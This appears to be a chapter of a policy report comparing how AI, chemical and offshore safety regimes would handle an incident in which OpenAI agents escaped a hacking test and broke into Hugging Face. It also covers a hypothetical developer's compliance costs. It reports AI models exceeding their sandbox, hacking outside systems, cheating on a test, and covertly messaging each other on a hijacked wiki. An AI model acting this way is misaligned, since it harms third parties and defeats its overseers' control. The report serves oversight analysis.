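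## One incident and one company under every regime

In July 2026 two OpenAI models left a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Most AI rules apply fully only once a company has released a model, so nearly all of them are hard to apply to this incident. They are easier to apply to a hypothetical developer that trains a model, releases it and then sells a hiring tool built on it, because the laws were written with that order in mind.

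### The break-in

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. Five days later OpenAI said that the attackers were AI agents built on two of its own models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains that OpenAI was measuring the models' hacking skills and had switched off safeguards that normally block such work. The models were supposed to solve the test problems in isolation, but they got out and went to Hugging Face's systems for the answers, apparently without anyone telling them to.

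Fatimah (2026) reported in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the hack a "significant security incident". Nobody was injured and the financial damage was limited, which mattered a great deal legally.

Forlini reports in *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) that OpenAI and two independent research firms published technical reports on 26 August, but that OpenAI still left some facts out. Axios reported the most important finding for a regulator in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). An authority told of those signs might have had time to intervene.

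### Did OpenAI have to tell Brussels?

Article 55 of the EU Act requires providers of systemic-risk models to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". This duty had applied since August 2025, but until 2 August 2026 the Office could only "engage informally" with providers, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

Legal commentators disagree about whether the reporting duty covered this incident. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, thinks it probably didn't, because the Act exempts testing before a model goes on the market and, on his reading, the duty applies only to models already on the market. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, thinks it did, but warns that future incidents may not be reportable.

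GPT-5.6 had gone on general sale a week before Hugging Face disclosed the attack, which is one reason to think OpenAI had a duty to report. But OpenAI said the unreleased model was chiefly responsible, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. If that model had acted alone, it would be much harder to argue that OpenAI had to report anything.

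The harm must also be serious enough. The Act's definition, which DLA Piper (2025) quotes, covers death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. A break-in that caused limited damage doesn't clearly fit any of these. The Code of Practice is clearer, since it gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. Its reporting duties also cover a model's whole lifecycle, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. OpenAI signed the Code, so it had probably promised to report an incident that the Act may not have required it to report.

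Brando Benifei, a rapporteur who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post. Yicai, a Chinese business news outlet, reported that he wanted the AI Office to use its powers more actively.

Commission officials gave a different account on 31 July, saying that OpenAI had told them privately about the incident before the news became public, according to Foo, in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Anthropic had done the same after its own models broke into three companies' systems during tests. This only partly weakens Benifei's complaint, because the Commission learned of both incidents from the companies and no EU official had detected either one.

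Both companies then handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of how models are used. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported that the EU was investigating both companies and that the cases raised the question of whether the Act covers a model that escapes from a test.

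The Office can now order GPT-5.6 off the EU market, and in an emergency it might be able to block the research model's release there. It probably could not stop OpenAI from running another test in California.

### One definition in three states

Of the three state laws, only California's SB 53 was in force in July. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define a critical safety incident in the same words, so they would have led to the same arguments.

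Arnold and Llerena work through the definition. Three of its four categories require actual harm, such as an injury, so they don't apply. The fourth covers a model that uses deception to get around its developer's controls, and it has three conditions:

1. The model must have used deceptive techniques against the developer. This is arguable, because the models cheated on OpenAI's test but may not have tried to hide it.
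2. The deception must have happened outside a test designed to produce it. This condition is probably met, since OpenAI was testing hacking skills and hadn't planned an attack on a real company.
3. The incident must show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. This is the hardest to satisfy, because a break-in with limited damage is a long way from mass casualties.

Because each condition is in doubt, Arnold and Llerena think it is unclear whether the laws cover the incident. If the laws don't cover it, it makes no difference that New York's deadline is 72 hours and California's is usually 15 days.

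The two lawyers object that a company may need a full investigation to know whether its model deceived it, yet reports are supposed to prompt such investigations. A company that does report has to supply little more than the date and a brief summary. The lawyers would rather require companies to report anything that would change what the government or public knows about the risks, which would easily include a model unexpectedly escaping a test.

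No state agency could have ordered OpenAI to stop the test. California's Attorney General didn't sue until November.

### Washington and the proposed laws

Under President Trump's June executive order, companies can voluntarily let officials examine a model before releasing it to partners. The order didn't require OpenAI to tell the government about an accident during testing, and the framework for reviews wasn't finished in July.

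The Commerce Department might still have had the strongest power of any authority. Its June order to Anthropic barred the company's foreign employees from using Fable and Mythos, so a similar letter could have disrupted OpenAI's internal use of a model that no customer had seen. The administration instead negotiated the voluntary September accord. There is no published rule for why a jailbreak justified an emergency order but an actual break-in didn't.

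The three proposals in Congress would have produced different results. MONITOR's main requirement is approval before release, so it would have done little about an internal test. FRONTIER would have required a report, because it counts any loss of control as a critical incident. Under the SAFE AI draft, government evaluators would have examined the model before OpenAI used it internally, and Hugging Face would have had a claim against OpenAI for the damage.

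### The same accident at a chemical plant

Suppose a chemical plant that is still testing a new unit releases a cloud of chlorine that drifts onto a neighbour's land, and by luck nobody breathes it. In the United States, process safety management rules cover the plant even if it has never sold anything. Like the bleach factory whose valve stuck, the plant must investigate the release but doesn't have to report it to OSHA, because nobody was hurt.

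The duty to investigate near misses would have been most useful before July. If OpenAI had had that duty, it might have started a formal investigation into the warning signs weeks before the attack. But OSHA wouldn't have known about the investigation unless an inspector happened to ask.

Europe's Seveso III directive requires an operator to inform the authority as soon as practicable after a major accident. An accident can count as major if it causes serious danger but no injury, which makes this a much better trigger for reporting than California's. The authority must also prohibit operation if the site's safety measures are seriously deficient.

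Under the British offshore rules, the question would have come up earlier still. Running a hacking test with the usual safeguards off is like making a material change to an offshore platform, which can't take effect until the regulator accepts it. OpenAI would have had to explain in writing why the models couldn't get out. It might have convinced the regulator, since HSE's assessors have relied on operators' written claims without verifying them. But an assessor who knew about the warning signs would have had good grounds to refuse.

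### A developer with $50 billion in revenue

Suppose an American company with annual revenue of $50 billion decides in January 2028 to train a new model with 3 × 10^26 operations. It will then build a hiring tool on the model and sell both products in the United States and the EU. By then the EU's rules for hiring tools and all three state laws should apply, unless legislators approve another delay.

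#### Before training

The model will use 30 times the EU's threshold and three times the states'. If training takes 90 days at a steady pace, the model will pass 10^25 operations on the third day and 10^26 on the thirtieth. The company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of knowing that the model will cross the EU's threshold, rather than waiting until it does. The privacy lawyer Haley Fine explains in *CA's SB 53, EU AI Act are both governance frameworks* that SB 53 covers a company as soon as it begins training a model of this size.

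The company must also publish a safety framework for the states and, if it has signed the EU's Code, provide a similar one to the AI Office. It files a disclosure statement in New York and pays the oversight office's fees. It can then start training without anyone approving the plan.

#### Before release

The company tests the model against its own framework and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Under the Code, it normally brings in outside evaluators and sends the AI Office a report by the day of release. The states also require it to publish a report. At the federal level, it can ask whether the government's classified benchmark covers the model and, if so, offer up to 30 days of early access. It will probably do this because of what happened to Fable.

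The hiring tool goes through internal control separately, like the start-up's CV-ranking tool. But because this company also makes the underlying model, it deals with the AI Office, which the European Parliament says has exclusive competence over most such systems. The Office doesn't have to examine the tool before the first employer buys it.

The American frontier laws require nothing specific for the hiring tool, since they deal with catastrophes. A rejected applicant in Ohio would have to rely on ordinary discrimination law.

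#### After release

Suppose the tool turns out to have ranked thousands of older applicants too low. In the EU this is a serious incident, and the company generally has 15 days to report it. The Commission's draft guidance lists discriminatory recruitment software as an example but counts only large-scale violations, according to A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents*. None of the three state laws requires the company to report it.

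If the model instead breaks into a hospital network and puts patients in imminent danger, California and New York both require a report within 24 hours. The Code allows two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Even without an incident, the company updates its model report for the AI Office at least every six months, with some exceptions, and pays for a yearly audit in Illinois.

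### What the company could lose

The EU's fines rise with a company's turnover, while American fines are fixed amounts. With annual revenue of $50 billion, the company takes in about $137 million a day, or $95,000 a minute.

| Breach | Maximum fine | Time to take in that much revenue |
|---|---|---|
| EU Act, prohibited practice (7%) | $3.5 billion | 26 days |
| EU Act, main duties on the model or the hiring tool (3%) | $1.5 billion | 11 days |
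| RAISE Act, later violation | $3 million | 32 minutes |
| RAISE Act, first violation | $1 million | 11 minutes |
| SB 53, each violation | $1 million | 11 minutes |
| OSHA, each wilful or repeated violation | $165,514 | Under 2 minutes |

The 7 percent fine would apply if, for example, the hiring tool read applicants' emotions from video interviews. For breaches of the company's other duties, the maximum fine is $1.5 billion, which could apply once to the model and again to the tool. An authority would rarely impose the maximum, but even 1 percent of it, $15 million, is five times New York's largest fine for a single violation.

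Suppose a proper set of safety tests costs $10 million. By Braithwaite's inequality, a company that cares only about money will pay for the tests if the chance of being caught times the fine exceeds $10 million. At the EU's maximum fine, a chance of 1 in 150 is enough. At SB 53's $1 million per violation, the company would skip the tests even if it were certain to be caught, unless California counted more than ten violations. If the computing for this model cost $300 million, the vetoed SB 1047 would have allowed penalties of up to $30 million for a first violation and $90 million for later ones.

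A shutdown can cost nearly as much as the EU's 3 percent fine. If half of the company's sales depend on its best model, losing that model for 19 days, as Anthropic lost Fable, would cost about $1.3 billion. Anthropic's shutdown took only a private letter, whereas the European Commission must give a company at least 21 days to reply before fining it.

### A stronger model below the threshold

A year later, the company trains a second model with 8 × 10^25 operations. It is better than the first because the company has found better training methods and data.

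Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the state of the art. He added that public estimates of their training computation had typically been too high. The definition of a frontier model in California, New York and Illinois therefore excludes most of the models that a leading developer released that year.

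The imagined company would remain a large developer under the state laws because of its first model. But it wouldn't have to publish a risk report for its second, more dangerous model, or report an incident that involved only that model. However, Fine points out that SB 53 counts later fine-tuning and other material changes towards a model's total. Another 3 × 10^25 operations of training would bring the second model to 1.1 × 10^26, and the law would then cover it.

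The EU would still cover the second model, which is eight times over its threshold, but that margin is also shrinking. Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025) that AI training becomes about six times more efficient each year. If so, matching the company's first model would take about 5 × 10^25 operations after one year, which is below the states' threshold, and about 8 × 10^24 after two years, which is below the EU's.

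Meanwhile, chips become cheaper and more companies can afford large training runs, so a fixed threshold also starts to cover models far behind the leading edge. It then misses some of the strongest models while burdening weaker ones. Chemical thresholds don't have this problem, because 1,500 pounds of chlorine is as poisonous today as it was when OSHA wrote its rule in 1992.

Computation is still useful to regulators. Kaplan called it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, and it remains the only measure available before training. But it has become a less reliable guide, which is another reason to let officials add models below the computation threshold, as the European Commission can. FRONTIER's approach, based on how much a company spends on AI research and development, would avoid part of the problem by covering the second model along with the first. More efficient training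 doesn't weaken the NSA's benchmark, because it measures hacking ability directly.

### The five questions for every regime

The last three rows of this table are proposals in Congress.

| Regime | Who sets the standard? | Who checks? | When does an outsider first check? | Who can stop it? | What can a breach cost? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU high-risk systems | The Act, with details from standards bodies | The provider, or a notified body for some biometric systems | Usually after sale | National authority or AI Office | Up to 3% of turnover |
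| EU systemic-risk models | The Act and Code, with risk tiers the company writes | The company, evaluators it chooses, and the AI Office if it decides to | Before release under the Code, with exceptions | European Commission | Up to 3% of turnover |
| US process safety management | OSHA, with details from the plant | The plant, and occasionally an inspector | After start-up, if at all | A court, at OSHA's request | $165,514 per wilful violation |
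| British offshore safety case | The law, with measures the operator proposes | An independent verifier and the regulator | Before start-up | The regulator | Prosecution or suspension |
| Seveso III, upper tier | The directive, with measures the operator proposes | The national authority | Before start-up | The national authority | Prohibition and national penalties |
| California, SB 53 | The developer's own framework | Nobody routinely | After release, if at all | No agency | $1 million per violation |
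| New York, RAISE Act | The developer's framework, plus any rules the office adds | The oversight office, from the company's filings | No set time | No agency | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois, SB 315 | The developer's own framework | An auditor | Every year | No agency | Civil penalties |
| Federal pre-release review | The NSA director, in secret | CAISI and the NSA | Before release, if the developer agrees | Officially nobody, but the Commerce Department has done it | Officially nothing, but possibly a lost market |
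| MONITOR Act | A federal regulator | Private verifiers | Before release | The regulator, by withholding approval | No lawful release without approval |
| SAFE AI draft | The government | Government evaluators | Before internal use | The Commerce Secretary | Civil penalties and liability for harm to others |
| Revised FRONTIER Act | Mostly the developer, with no binding federal safety standards | Private verifiers | During evaluation | The government, by ordering a halt | Penalties, which an earlier draft set at $1 million per violation |

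### The company always writes first

In all of these regimes, the company does the first analysis. The bleach factory studies its own pipes, the oil company writes its own safety case, and the AI developer decides which risks its framework covers. Even under licensing, a drug company runs the trials on which the FDA bases its decision. CSIS compared nine frameworks for advanced AI, including state bills, the EU's Code and an industry proposal. Under all nine, the developer is expected to write a safety framework, publish at least part of it, assess the risks and reduce them.

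With a new technology, an authority almost has to start from the company's analysis, because the people who built the model know the most about it. The drawback is that the authority also starts from the company's mistakes. METR's review of Anthropic's risk report is an example of what a critical reader can find, but METR could see only what Anthropic showed it.

Authorities depend on companies even to learn that something has gone wrong. In the spring, OpenAI agents took over a dormant German wiki and exchanged messages on it for two months, leaving about 18,000 posts. Outside researchers discovered this, not OpenAI or the AI Office, according to The Next Web. OpenAI sent the Commission an incident report, but the Commission wouldn't say when. In a separate case known as RubyGems, the Commission knew about the incident but had received no formal report, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a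 pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. The Act doesn't make clear how serious an incident has to be before a company must report it.

Arnold and Llerena point out that when disclosure is voluntary, a company that describes its accidents in detail attracts more scrutiny than a competitor that keeps quiet. Compulsory reporting would reduce this disadvantage, but it can't help with accidents the company hasn't noticed.

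More staff would help authorities check for themselves. In July the AI Office had 145 people, including 38 working on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). The Commission had asked for another 38 people in the 2027 budget. But staff in Brussels can't watch a test in San Francisco. The evaluators that the SAFE AI draft would place inside companies would have a better chance of seeing one, as long as company staff told them which tests were running.

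### If the authority does nothing

If the imagined developer finishes its model in June and the responsible official is ill for a month, the launch goes ahead in the EU and the three states but is delayed under MONITOR or a British-style safety case. If the delay reduced sales by 5 percent, it would cost the company about $205 million.

Whether a company can launch without the authority's answer matters even when nobody is ill. If it can, it has less reason to reply quickly, and the authority has to hurry to finish before the release date. Requiring a licence removes that deadline, but a slow or timid agency can then hold up a good product for months without having to defend a refusal.

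A deadline, like the FDA's old 60-day limit or the one De Mooy proposes for the federal AI review, protects companies from indefinite delay, but it also means that an overworked agency approves things without deciding to.

### Who has to prove it?

Most dangerous decisions about AI will involve incomplete evidence, so it matters which side has the burden of proof. Before the break-in, OpenAI could not have proved that its test environment would hold, and no authority could have proved that it would fail. An authority that had to prove danger would have let the test proceed. If OpenAI had been required to prove the test was safe, it would have had to explain why the warning signs didn't matter.

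OSHA usually has the burden of proof, and for a hazard its specific rules don't cover, it has to show that the industry recognised the danger. The European Commission needs a "serious and substantiated concern" before it can order a company to reduce a model's risk. In a British prosecution, however, the employer has to prove that it couldn't reasonably have done more.

The provider of a hiring tool must first show that the tool meets the EU's requirements, but if the provider follows a harmonised standard, much of the burden of proof shifts to the authority. That is reasonable if the standard is good. It would be unwise for the largest models, because nobody yet knows how to write a standard that reliably separates safe models from dangerous ones.

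Putting the burden on the company also has limits. A company can write a persuasive but wrong argument, as BAE did for the Nimrod, and an official without the expertise to challenge it may accept it. Anthropic had a different problem in June, when the order that closed Fable gave no specific details of what was wrong.

### How quickly can anyone say stop?

An authority's power to stop a model depends on how quickly it can act and on where the model is. The Commerce Department and Britain's offshore regulator can act without going to court. Federal OSHA needs a court order to close a plant, and California's Attorney General would probably need one to halt a model.

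The European Commission has broad formal powers, but they apply only to the EU's market. If it ordered the imagined company's model off sale in the EU, customers in Chicago could still buy it and the company's staff could still use it in California. An order that only affects sales may have no effect on a model that is still being tested.

Chemical and offshore regulators avoid this problem because they have authority over the site and can stop a dangerous operation there whether or not the operator has sold anything. An AI authority with the same power could order a developer to halt a training run or an internal test, and its orders would have to apply in the country where the computers are. That power would have been useful in July, while the models were still on OpenAI's machines, but only if someone had told the authority that the test was taking place.
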